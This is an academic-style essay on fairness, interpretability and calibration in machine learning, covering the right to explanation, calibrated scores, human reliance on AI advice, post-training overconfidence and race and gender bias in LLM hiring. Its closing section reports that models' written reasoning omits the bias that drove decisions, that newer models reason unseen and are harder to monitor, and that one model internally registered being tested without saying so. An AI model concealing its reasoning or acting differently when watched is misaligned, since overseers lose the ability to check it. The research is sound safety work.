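In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2021) argues that people subject to an institution's decisions have a right to an explanation. For her, a right protects an important interest that many people share by limiting what decision-makers may do. The interest here is informed self-advocacy, the ability to put one's own case to decision-makers and to adjust one's behaviour to their rules. It matters most in hierarchical institutions that people can't choose to avoid. If people can't see how such an institution decides, they can't challenge its mistakes or plan around its rules. Vredenburgh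 concludes that explanations are necessary to protect this interest and that the burden of providing them is tolerable.

The right covers two kinds of explanation, both based on rules. A causal explanation would give the applicant the rule that led to her refusal and the facts about her that triggered it, so she could point out that she has repaid the debt. A normative explanation would give her the bank's reasons for thinking the rule is justified, so she could argue that the rule is bad even though the bank applied it correctly.

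In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, Seth Lazar gives a different reason for explanations. Lazar argues that the public must be able to know how those who govern use their power, and to challenge them if necessary. Opaque computer systems may make that impossible. On this view, those who govern owe the public an explanation even if no individual wants to appeal.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people access to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision about them. *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* notes that lawyers disagree about whether this amounts to a right to an explanation.

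Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, reply that no such right exists in most cases and for most kinds of explanation. They reject several versions, including a right to an explanation of a particular bureaucratic decision and a right based on public reason, the idea that those in power must justify their decisions in terms all citizens could accept. They accept that explanations are sometimes important, but think a general right is often unnecessary, impossible to fulfil or misdirected.

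The bank could let the refused applicant check and correct her records and then have a different officer reconsider her case. If that reliably fixed the mistake, she might not need an explanation. However, she would find it hard to appeal without knowing what to dispute, and correcting her records would not help her argue that the rule itself was unfair. Other procedures can therefore replace part of what Vredenburgh wants to protect, but probably not all of it.

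People also disagree about how much accuracy is lost when decisions must be explained. An explanation can help someone argue her case only if it is true and she can check it. The bank can easily meet both conditions if its rule is to refuse anyone who has missed two payments in the past year. If its score comes from thousands of small decision trees, there may be no short rule to report, and the bank would have to choose a simpler model. In the experiments on predicting reoffending, simpler models lost little or no accuracy. The loss could be greater where nobody can state in advance what makes a good candidate, as in hiring for a new kind of job. Human experts often can't fully explain their best judgments either.

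Present methods probably wouldn't satisfy the right. Deck and colleagues found little guidance on how to design explanations that support self-advocacy, and no adequate tests of existing proposals. In one experiment they cite, explanations had no effect on whether people felt properly informed. These findings are a reason to improve explanations, but they don't show that people have no right to them.

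### Causes outside the model

Some unfair outputs remain puzzling even when people understand the model completely. Smart and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Beyond Model Interpretability*, borrow an example from the philosopher Alan Garfinkel. A teacher decides in advance to give a class of 50 students one A, 24 Bs and 25 Cs. Mary gets the A because her final is the best and the teacher allows only one. Saying that she wrote an original and thoughtful final doesn't fully explain her grade, since several students might have done so. The limit of one A is part of the grading system, and nobody could find it by reading her final.

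They call such an explanation socio-structural when it refers to the laws, institutions and customs that shape people's options. They mainly apply the idea to healthcare. A model that predicts which patients will return to hospital might rely heavily on how much each patient's care cost in the past year. If members of one racial group have been unable to afford the care they needed, their costs will be low even when they are very ill, so the model will underestimate their risk. An explanation that lists past costs as the most important feature would be correct but leave out why costs are a poor guide for this group.

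Here is an extreme version with invented numbers. A hospital offers extra help to anyone whose care it expects to cost at least $7,500 next year. Black and white patients are equally ill, but Black patients have less access to care, so their care will cost $6,000 each, while white patients' care will cost $9,000 each. A model predicts these costs perfectly. The hospital would find no errors for either group, whether it checked the predicted costs or which patients reach $7,500, but it would give all the extra help to white patients.

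The fault is that the model uses cost as a measure of need. An auditor who compared its predictions with the recorded costs would find nothing wrong, and neither would an engineer who checked every step of the calculation. To see the fault, someone has to measure illness separately and know why equally ill people receive different amounts of care.

Smart and Kasirzadeh want to keep explanations of models, including those that trace the computations inside a neural network, and add facts about society where the decision has serious social effects. In the hospital's case, anyone who knows both that the model predicts costs and that access to care is unequal can see the problem. But the hospital could tell people in a sentence that the model predicts costs, without examining the model's internal computations.

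This example also strengthens one part of Vredenburgh's argument. A causal explanation would tell a Black patient that the hospital refused her extra help because it expected her care to cost too little. That is true, but she may not know what to do with it. A normative explanation would require the hospital to justify treating cost as a measure of need, which was its mistake.

### Is interpretability a goal of its own?

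If interpretability is only a means of finding unfairness, it doesn't belong beside fairness on a list of basic goals, because listing both would count part of fairness twice. Krishnan is largely right about detecting bias. Explanations can suggest where to look, but outcome data are usually stronger evidence, and the experiments give little reason to expect people to correct biased decisions just because they have seen an explanation.

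The case for treating interpretability as a separate goal therefore rests mainly on what people are owed. Imagine a lender whose model is calibrated within groups and has equal error rates across them, which can happen when the groups have the same base rates. If Vredenburgh is right, the lender still wrongs the people it refuses when it can't tell them why, and improving those statistics wouldn't change that.

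This complaint is arguably about fairness too. Deck and colleagues distinguish fair outcomes from fair procedures and from informational fairness, which requires decision-makers to give people adequate information about a decision and how they reached it. In this broader sense, explaining a refusal is part of treating someone fairly. But the lender still has to check separately whether its error rates are equal and whether it explains its decisions adequately, because neither implies the other.

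The two purposes also call for different explanations. An auditor looking for bias may want a technical summary of the features that influence thousands of decisions, while an applicant who was refused a loan needs a reason specific to her case that she can understand and dispute. A single explanation designed for both may not work for either, so a lender should test each version on the people who will use it.

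## Does a calibrated probability mean anything to a person who cannot follow the model?

Suppose a bank can't explain why it refused an applicant, but tells her that its calibrated model puts her chance of repaying at 65%. Calibration means that 65% of all applicants with that score will repay. Torabian and Urner point out that this tells her little about herself unless she has some idea who the other applicants are. With a complex model, she usually has none. Their incomes and debts may be quite different from hers, and people who do resemble her may repay 90% of the time, or 40%. Torabian and Urner call the promise of calibration "meaningless" in such cases.

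Hu raised a similar problem by asking which of the many groups a person belongs to gives the right probability for her. Here the model already determines the group, but the applicant can't tell which one it is.

Still, a calibrated probability can be useful to some users who cannot follow the model. Suppose a loan officer knows nothing about an applicant except a calibrated probability of repayment, and considers refusing someone who would repay as bad as lending to someone who would not. She should lend whenever the probability is above 0.5, and she doesn't need to know how the model sorts people. An officer who has also met the applicant has a harder decision, because she has to combine the probability with her own impression without knowing what the model has already taken into account.

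### Five requirements

Torabian and Urner list five properties that a model should have if people are to learn from its scores:

1. The scores are calibrated.
2. Some threshold on the scores classifies cases as accurately as any method could.
3. Each score equals the true frequency of the outcome among cases with the same features.
4. The sets of cases that share a score, called cells, are few and mean something to the user.
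5. A case with a higher true probability never gets a lower score than a case with a lower one.

Calibration and accuracy don't imply each other, and even together they don't guarantee true probabilities. Suppose one type of applicant repays 90% of the time and an equally common type repays 70% of the time. A model that gives both types 0.8 is calibrated, and at a threshold of 0.5 it makes the same decisions as the true probabilities would, but 0.8 is too low for the first type and too high for the second.

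The missing condition is strict monotonicity, a stricter version of the fifth property. It requires cases with different true probabilities to get different scores, in the right order. Torabian and Urner prove that a model gives the true probabilities exactly when it is both calibrated and strictly monotonic. Under strict monotonicity, people with the same score have the same true probability, so the share of them with the outcome equals that probability. Calibration requires the score to equal that share.

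The order of the scores also matters directly to users. Someone who sees scores of 0.57 and 0.89 may find the exact numbers hard to interpret but can still conclude that the second case is more likely to have the outcome. Calibration can make this ordering less accurate. In one of Torabian and Urner's examples, a model gives a lower score to four cases with true probabilities of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 1, and a higher score to four cases with true probabilities of 0.2. Calibration changes the scores to 0.325 and 0.2, which reverses their order. Of the 16 pairs with one case from each set of four, the model now ranks 12 wrongly instead of 4.

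### Cells that people can recognise

Keeping the cells few and recognisable usually means giving up the true probabilities. In this example, a complex model finds a pattern in applicants' spending that no loan officer could describe, while a simple model uses only income:

| 100 applicants of each type | True chance of repaying | Complex score | Simple score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady income, good pattern | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
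| Steady income, bad pattern | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Irregular income, good pattern | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Irregular income, bad pattern | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.40 |

Both scores are calibrated. An applicant in the third row can easily understand the simple score: 40% of people with irregular incomes repay. But the bank will probably refuse her because of it, although her real chance of repaying is 65%. The complex score is right about her, but she can't tell which applicants it groups her with. The complex score's resolution is 0.083, about twice the simple score's 0.040. Merging cases can also reduce the number of places disadvantaged groups receive, as Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved.

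Torabian and Urner tested how much a recognisable model gives up in practice. They used a decision tree, in which each endpoint is a cell that a person can describe by reading the questions leading to it. They compared it with Platt scaling and isotonic regression, two standard methods that adjust another model's scores, and with a more elaborate tree-based method. The table shows on how many of 36 public datasets each method came first or tied for first:

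| Method | Squared error | Classification | Ranking | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 21 | 22 | 27 | 7 |
| Isotonic regression | 25 | 24 | 28 | 14 |
| Probability calibration tree | 31 | 31 | 32 | 26 |
| Decision tree | 24 | 24 | 19 | 21 |

The decision tree did about as well as the two standard methods on squared error and classification, and better on calibration. It did worst on ranking, probably because everyone in the same cell, or endpoint of the tree, gets the same score. Torabian and Urner consider the weaker ranking acceptable in exchange for interpretability. Their comparison counts wins, so it doesn't show how far behind a method was when it lost. They pruned the trees to predict well, not to keep them short enough to read, and they didn't test whether anyone understood the cells.

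### Uncertainty as a kind of transparency

Torabian and Urner warn that an unexplained score may be worse than none, because a high number can create a false sense of certainty. In *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency*, Bhatt, Antorán and colleagues (2021) want designers to report a model's uncertainty as well as explain its answers, because an explanation of how the model reached an answer may not show whether the answer is likely to be wrong, or whether the model had enough data on similar cases.

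This kind of transparency requires calibration. Bhatt and colleagues imagine a tool for diagnosing breast cancer that passes a case to a doctor whenever its estimated chance of error is above 5%. An underconfident tool wastes the doctor's time on cases it had right, while an overconfident one gives patients unreliable diagnoses that no doctor has checked. They call calibration a "precursor" to transparency, since a miscalibrated score gives people false information about the model.

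The two papers are compatible, because calibration can be necessary but not sufficient for a score to be informative. Bhatt and colleagues add that many people misread probabilities, so a reader can come away from a calibrated forecast with the wrong probability. In a survey they cite, 20% of Germans and Americans couldn't say which of 1%, 5% and 10% was the biggest risk. In another study, readers of a climate report took "very likely" to mean a probability of about 60%, although the report's guidelines defined it as more than 90%.

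### Calibration can change an explanation

Calibration may also improve explanations of a model's predictions. In *Calibrate to Interpret*, Scafarto, Posocco and Bonnefoy (2022) calibrated five image classifiers and compared their saliency maps from before and after. These maps highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the classifier.

One calibration method that Scafarto and colleagues used, temperature scaling, divides a classifier's raw outputs by a constant before converting them into probabilities. This changes the classifier's confidence but never its answer. The maps still changed, especially those from two methods that hide parts of an image and record how the score changes. To test the maps, the researchers blurred the highlighted pixels in order of importance. For these two methods, the score fell faster after calibration, which suggests that the new maps identified the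 important pixels more accurately. Maps from methods that use the classifier's internal workings improved little.

A likely reason is that an overconfident classifier's score barely moves when part of the image disappears. Suppose the classifier chooses between two answers, and hiding an object lowers its raw output from 6 to 4. The probability falls only from 0.998 to 0.982. If temperature scaling divides the outputs by 3, the same change lowers the probability from 0.88 to 0.79, which is much easier to detect.

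The benefit may be narrower than the paper's title suggests. Scafarto and colleagues left out three other popular methods because calibration had little effect on them in early tests. They also call the new maps more readable, but they measured readability by computing how smooth the maps were and didn't ask any users.

### Explaining why a model is unsure

An explanation can also cover the uncertainty. A doctor who sees only a probability of 60% doesn't know why the diagnosis is uncertain, but if she learns that two test results conflict, she can repeat a test.

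Sun, Warren and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*, propose a method of this kind for language models that check claims against documents. It has three steps:

1. Measure the model's uncertainty from the probabilities it gives to three verdicts: the documents support the claim, refute it or do neither.
2. Find the passages that most influenced the verdict, and label each pair as agreeing, conflicting or unrelated.
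3. Have the model write an explanation of its uncertainty based on the three most important pairs.

Sun and colleagues tested whether the explanations reflected the model's real uncertainty by inserting random words into the text. A faithful explanation should be more likely to mention a word that changed the uncertainty a lot. When they simply asked the models to explain their uncertainty, the correlation between a word's effect and whether the explanation mentioned it was negative in all six combinations of model and dataset. Their method raised the correlation to between zero and about 0.10, but even the best result accounts for only about 1% of the variation. People still rated the new explanations as more helpful and informative than the ordinary ones, so users can't be relied on to notice when an explanation is unfaithful.

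*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) tested these explanations on 208 people. Each participant saw eight claims with a model's verdict and its percentage certainty, and decided whether to use the verdict or do more research. One group saw explanations of the verdict, another explanations of the uncertainty, and a third no explanation. Everyone could open the documents the model had used.

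Participants in all three groups found the documents most useful, whether the model was right or wrong. Those given explanations used the documents less, but went back to them when an explanation seemed weak. People who trusted the model more tended to use its explanations, while those who trusted it less tended to rely on the documents. Sun warns in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) that relying on explanations alone is risky, because an explanation can be readable and persuasive without matching how the model reached its decision. Participants found explanations particularly helpful when the model was right or highly certain. High certainty did not indicate a correct verdict in this experiment, because the researchers had chosen the claims so that the model was wrong as often when its certainty was high as when it was low.

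### Scores or explanations?

A score or an explanation is useful in practice if it helps people trust a model when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) describes an early experiment with 72 participants. They guessed whether people in a census earned more than $50,000, then chose between their own answer and the model's. Half also saw the model's confidence.

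Participants who saw the model's confidence score followed the model more often when its confidence was above 80%, while the others followed it about equally often at every level. But their final answers were no more accurate than the others'. The cases that were hard for the model were also hard for people, who did worse than the model even when its confidence was low, so overruling it didn't help. In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues replaced the score with a chart of how much each feature had contributed to the prediction. They found no effect on trust or accuracy, but only nine people saw the chart.

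The wording of the score illustrates Torabian and Urner's complaint. Participants read that the model was correct a certain number of times out of ten "on individuals similar to this one". Calibration doesn't support that statement, because it covers people with the same score, who may not be similar in any other way.

A score also helps little if it doesn't separate the model's right answers from its wrong ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) calls the ability to separate them metacognitive sensitivity, which is close to resolution, and finds that people can make better decisions with an AI that has more of it.

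More recent experiments suggest that the best kind of help depends on the task. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave people visual puzzles and logic questions from a law school admission test, chosen so that the AI was right on six out of ten. People got 25% of the puzzles right alone and 54% to 61% with the AI's answer. Adding probabilities, a written explanation or a heatmap made no significant difference. In a separate study of 27 people, explanations of such puzzles raised participants' confidence but not their accuracy.

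The results for the logic questions were very different:

| Shown with the AI's answer | Accuracy | Accepted the AI's right answers | Corrected its wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| Explanation by an expert | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Explanation by the AI | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

Only the people who saw the AI's own explanations did better than the AI alone, which was right 60% of the time. This is probably because they could check a verbal argument against the question step by step, which is harder with a description of shapes. Even so, they missed more than half of the AI's mistakes. Each group had only 20 people, so the exact figures are uncertain.

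These results don't show that calibrated probabilities are useless. Choosing items by whether the AI got them right can destroy calibration, because it changes how often the AI is right at each level of confidence. On the visual puzzles, the probabilities also contained useful information that people didn't fully use. Cohen and colleagues calculated that accuracy would have been 69.5% if a computer had accepted the AI's answer whenever its top two probabilities were far apart and kept the person's answer otherwise. The people who saw the probabilities reached 60.5%.

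*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports findings consistent with the results for logic questions and fact-checking. When people answered questions with AI help, the AI's confidence only weakly predicted whether they switched to its answer. Explanations that cited specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching by 12%. Across these studies, people seem to benefit most from material they can check themselves.

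### When the user and the model are both confident

Even someone who understands probabilities perfectly can go wrong with a calibrated score. Suppose a doctor examines 250 patients and notes whether she is doubtful or confident that each one is ill. She then sees a model's score. The table shows how many patients are in fact ill:

| | Doctor doubtful | Doctor confident |
|---|---|---|
| Score 0.4 | 20 of 100 | 40 of 50 |
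| Score 0.6 | 40 of 50 | 20 of 50 |

The score is calibrated, since 60 of the 150 patients with a score of 0.4 are ill and so are 60 of the 100 with a score of 0.6. The doctor's confidence is informative too, because 60% of patients are ill when she is confident and 40% when she is doubtful. But among patients with a score of 0.6, only 40% are ill when she is confident. This could happen if an old scar on a scan looks like disease and raises both the score and her confidence.

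A sensible doctor would treat anyone who either she or the model thinks is probably ill, and would be right about 180 patients. She would be right about 190 if she treated only the patients on whom she and the model disagree. To discover that rule, she would have to trust a high score less when she agreed with it than when she disagreed.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, prove that this problem can arise with any number of confidence levels. They assume that a rational user never becomes less willing to act when her own confidence or the model's rises. In infinitely many situations, every decision rule that fits this assumption is worse than the best possible rule, even though the model is perfectly calibrated. The problem can remain even if each score is the true probability given the model's inputs, because the user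 may have other information. A model could therefore meet Torabian and Urner's requirement of true probabilities and still lead a rational user to make worse decisions than the best rule would.

The remedy is a property called human-alignment. It requires that the share of cases with the outcome never falls when the user's confidence or the model's rises. If this holds exactly, a rational user can follow the best rule. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that multicalibration is enough for human-alignment, to within a chosen tolerance, if cases are grouped by the user's level of confidence. In the example, the model would change its scores to 0.2 and 0.8 for patients the doctor is doubtful about, and to 0.8 and 0.4 for the others. Treating everyone with a score above 0.5 would then be right for 190 patients. The doctor would have to report her confidence before she saw the score, but she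 would no longer have to combine the two herself, because the score would already include her judgment.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez looked for this problem in 15,063 judgments by 471 Americans on four tasks, such as identifying a city from a photo. Participants' confidence rose with the model's, as the theory assumes. The city task had the least misalignment, and it was the only one in which participants with the model's help ranked cases better than the model alone. The tasks also differed in other ways, so this comparison can't show that alignment was the cause.

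Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, then ran an experiment with 703 people. In each round of a card game, a player saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed the colour of a card drawn at random. The player then saw a calibrated probability from an AI and could change the guess. The researchers varied the alignment by biasing which cards players saw. Players whose first guess was not the best one switched to the best colour at least 15 percentage points more often in the better-aligned groups.

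However, those players had also seen different cards, so alignment wasn't the only difference between the groups. In a cleaner comparison, the researchers kept the same bias in the cards and used multicalibration to adjust the AI's scores to players' confidence. The largest misalignment fell from 0.20 to 0.12, but players chose the best colour only about two percentage points more often. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez expect a larger gain from finer adjustments, which would require more data on how confident people are and how often they are right.

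## Does training a language model towards human preferences improve all three?

Several of the experiments on confidence and explanations used language models, which developers train specifically to do what people want. A language model starts as a predictor of text. Developers train it on a vast collection of documents to give a probability to every possible next word (strictly, every token, which can be part of a word). The result is a base model, which can continue a document but doesn't reliably answer questions. Developers then adjust it in up to three further stages, known as post-training:

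1. In supervised fine-tuning, they continue next-word training on a smaller set of good answers.
2. In preference training, people or other AI systems compare pairs of answers, and the training makes the preferred kind more likely. A common method is direct preference optimisation (DPO).
3. In reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards, the model attempts problems that a computer can check, and the training makes right answers more likely.

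Developers try to make a model helpful and harmless through post-training. If fairness, interpretability and calibration belonged to one alignment problem, we would expect post-training to improve all three.

### Why next-word training favours calibration

Next-word training uses the logarithmic score, which is a proper scoring rule. Suppose a base model gives a probability of 70% to answers that are right 60% of the time. Counting only whether each answer is right or wrong, its average penalty is

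−0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3 ≈ 0.696.

If it gave those answers 60% instead, the penalty would fall to about 0.673. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) prove that a model is calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its penalty. They then assume that a model trained on so much text has already made any improvement that is easy to learn. They can't fully prove this step, but it resembles the argument of Błasiok and colleagues about large neural networks.

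The same answer can have many wordings, so Nakkiran and colleagues measured confidence by sampling. They had a model answer each question 50 times, grouped the answers by meaning and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. If 35 of 50 answers mean "Paris", the model's confidence in Paris is 70%. They ran more than 650 evaluations on trivia and maths questions. Base models that answered in a word or a sentence were nearly all well calibrated, even the smallest ones. Many post-trained models were overconfident.

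Step-by-step reasoning also worsened calibration on maths problems, even in base models. According to the theory, this is because training can correct a model's confidence only if the model can predict, before it starts writing, how often it will reach each answer, and on a hard maths problem it usually can't. Base models that reasoned were underconfident because their most common answer was almost always right, but many of the 50 attempts gave other answers.

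### Confident errors after post-training

A right-or-wrong reward doesn't encourage calibration in this way. Suppose the evidence available to a model makes answer A 60% likely to be right and answer B 40% likely. The model gets its best expected logarithmic score by giving them probabilities of 60% and 40%. If it answers A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, it is right 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. Always answering A makes it right 60% of the time, so it earns the most right-or-wrong reward by giving A every time. Someone who then measures its confidence in A by sampling its answers will get 100% instead of 60%.

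DPO can have a similar effect, because it rewards a wider gap between the preferred and the rejected answer without setting an upper limit. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, followed a Llama model with 8 billion parameters through all the stages of post-training. At each stage they asked it 22,267 factual questions and counted an answer as near-certain if its words had an average probability of at least 0.95. The last column follows from their counts:

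| Stage | Near-certain and right | Near-certain and wrong | Share of near-certain answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.5% | 0.3% | 4% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 13.3% | 1.2% | 8% |
| After DPO | 21.3% | 2.8% | 12% |
| After right-or-wrong rewards | 24.6% | 3.8% | 13% |

The model became near-certain about four times as often, and its near-certain answers became about three times as likely to be wrong. We can't compare the last column directly with 5%, because the average probability of the words is higher than the probability of the whole answer. We can still compare the stages with each other, since the answers stayed about the same length.

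Huang and colleagues are less consistent about calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy. For one Llama model, they report large increases in two tables, from 0.018 to 0.26 in one and from 0.02–0.03 to 0.34–0.39 in the other.

Asking the question again doesn't expose many of these errors. When Huang and colleagues resampled the near-certain errors of post-trained models, they got the same wrong answer for 68% of them. They also tested a standard method that treats disagreement between samples as a sign of error. Its AUC, here the probability that it ranks a right answer above a wrong one, was 0.78 for base models but only 0.51 for post-trained ones, barely better than chance.

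This problem is more serious than the one researchers saw a few years ago. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) found that a preference-trained model looked badly miscalibrated, but that temperature scaling largely fixed it. The paper warned that more intensive training might do damage that temperature scaling couldn't repair. Temperature scaling can make a model less confident in all its answers, but it does little to restore a lost ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

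Supervised fine-tuning complicates the explanation, because it uses the same proper scoring rule as base training, yet near-certain errors quadrupled during this stage in the Llama model. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) also found overconfidence after supervised fine-tuning, on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. But in *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), supervised fine-tuning reduced a Qwen model's calibration error to 0.034, while DPO and reinforcement learning on the same data did not fix its calibration problem. The training data in that experiment covered all the test tasks, which may explain the difference. A proper scoring rule encourages calibration on questions like those in the training data, and general instruction datasets may not resemble a trivia quiz.

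Developers may also have had little reason to notice the damage. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that training improves what developers measure, and that they generally don't measure calibration. Most benchmarks score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it.

### A reward for honest confidence

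If the reward causes the problem, a better reward might solve it. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model write a confidence q after each answer, and subtract a Brier penalty from the usual reward:

reward = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right. If the model claims certainty, it earns 1 when it is right and −1 when it is wrong, for an average of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. If it states 0.3, it earns 0.51 when it is right and −0.09 when it is wrong, for an average of 0.09.

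In general, an answer with a chance p of being right earns an average of

p² − (q − p)².

The second term is zero only if the stated confidence is accurate. The first term grows with p, so the model also scores best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Not every proper scoring rule encourages that choice. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer with a 30% chance of being right and a stated confidence of 30% would earn about −0.31 on average, less than the 0 earned by a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero.

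Damani and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. They then tested it on these questions and on six other sets:

| Training | Accuracy, trained task | Calibration error, trained task | Accuracy, other tasks | Calibration error, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
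| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward with Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The ordinary reward lowered calibration error on the trained task from 0.53 to 0.37, but because the model gave more right answers, not because it expressed less confidence. A model that was right 63% of the time and always claimed certainty would also have an error of 0.37. On the other tasks, where accuracy hardly changed, calibration got worse. The Brier penalty nearly eliminated the error on the trained task and lowered accuracy by about one point, but the error on the other tasks was still large, at 0.21.

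The base model's poor result doesn't contradict Nakkiran and colleagues, because they measured how often a model gave the same answer, while Damani and colleagues asked it to write its confidence as a number. Next-word training can produce well-calibrated answer frequencies without teaching a model to report them.

The new reward can also produce calibration without resolution. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested it and two similar methods. Calibration error and the Brier score improved during training, but the models' confidence became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. The models used only a few confidence values, so training had little opportunity to reward better ones. An extra round of fine-tuning beforehand doubled the number of values and improved all three measures. Without such a step, a model may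 move towards the lazy lender's solution of giving every case the same score.

These results suggest that post-training damages calibration because of what it rewards, and that developers can repair much of the damage. None of these experiments tested whether the improved confidence estimates were equally accurate for questions from or about different social groups.

### Bias in realistic hiring tasks

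Developers have paid much more attention to race and gender bias. In simple tests, a language model often treats otherwise identical CVs alike whether the name suggests a Black or a white applicant, especially if its instructions warn against discrimination. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found that this equal treatment was fragile.

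Researchers asked models to decide which applicants to interview, and changed only the names on the CVs. With four different anti-bias instructions, the gaps in interview rates were close to zero. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. One open model's racial gap rose from 2 to 11 percentage points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, leading models at the time, developed gaps of 6 to 9 points.

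The gaps consistently favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language on one company's careers page was causing them, but removing it made little difference. Asking the leading models to reason step by step closed the gaps, but they returned when the instructions also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. An employer who tested a model with one set of instructions would therefore learn little about its bias with another.

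Since instructions were unreliable, Karvonen and Marks edited the models' internal activity. At each layer, a language model represents its input as a long list of numbers, which they treated as a point in space. Their method has four steps:

1. Run the model on artificial examples that differ in race or gender, and average the numbers for each group.
2. Find the direction that leads from one group's average to the other's.
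3. Find the midpoint between the two averages along that direction.
4. Whenever the model runs, move its internal activity to that midpoint, leaving everything else unchanged.

For example, if CVs with white names average 3 along the race direction and those with Black names average 1, the edit sets every CV to 2. In the four open models tested, the edit usually reduced the gap to less than one percentage point, and always to less than 2.5. The models' scores on a general-knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

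The edit also worked when the CVs had no names but mentioned a college. Models had favoured applicants with links to Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, over those with links to Georgetown or Emory. An edit based on race alone removed most of the difference, even though a college can also suggest other things, such as prestige.

Interpretability helped fairness here, though differently from the explanations that people failed to use in earlier experiments. Karvonen and Marks detected the bias from outside, by swapping names, as Krishnan would expect. Knowing how the models represent race then helped them reduce it. That knowledge is useful mainly to engineers, and it wouldn't help a rejected applicant argue her case.

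The test also covers only one kind of fairness. Lippert-Rasmussen's hiring committee would pass it, although its approval meant much less for women than for men. Karvonen and Marks couldn't measure error rates or calibration because they had no records of who did well in the job. Their edit might make calibration within groups harder in some settings, as ignoring sex does for risk tools.

The experiment also can't show whether post-training made the models more or less biased, because it didn't include their base versions. An older comparison suggests that preference training had little effect on bias. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* cites a 2022 study by Bai and colleagues in which preference-trained models had almost the same gender bias score as a base model set to choose its most probable words more often.

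### Does the written reasoning mention the bias?

Many post-trained models write out their reasoning before they answer. Anyone can read this reasoning, but it can leave out what influenced the answer, which limits how much it improves interpretability. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues found that models could give stereotyped answers and justify them without mentioning the stereotype. If race influenced a hiring decision, a reviewer might therefore find no mention of it in the text.

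Karvonen and Marks found the same problem in hiring. They searched the written justifications of three leading models for words about race and gender, and also had GPT-4o review them. Neither method found any mention, even where interview rates clearly differed. They then examined Claude 4 Sonnet, which was trained to reason step by step, on 63 CVs where changing the applicant's race or gender had reversed the decision. Its reasoning also never mentioned race or gender.

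A recruiter who read only the reasoning would have seen plausible comments about skills and experience. Karvonen and Marks suggest that written reasoning may be more faithful on hard problems, where a model needs the intermediate steps to reach its answer. Screening a CV is easy enough that a model can decide without those steps and then write a plausible justification.

Newer models may be harder to check in this way. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) reported growing concern at Anthropic that models do more of their thinking without writing it down. For example, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Lindsey also cites OpenAI's finding that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

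Researchers therefore want to inspect the internal activity. Lindsey's team used to aim for a full account of how a model works. This has proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on safety work that can help within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Translating internal activity into ordinary language has been more successful. Anthropic already uses monitors based on this approach, but Lindsey's team doesn't think they are reliable enough to be the main defence.

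*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one such translator. It uses two language models, one that turns a piece of internal activity into a description and another that tries to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the activity, but nothing directly rewards it for being true or clear. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions revealed cases where the model represented internally that it was being tested but didn't mention this in its written output.

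The translator can also reveal a user's gender or occupation when a model has inferred it from context. This would help someone auditing a hiring system, but a model can represent an applicant's gender without using it in the decision. The auditor would still need to swap the names or edit the representation to see whether the decision changed.

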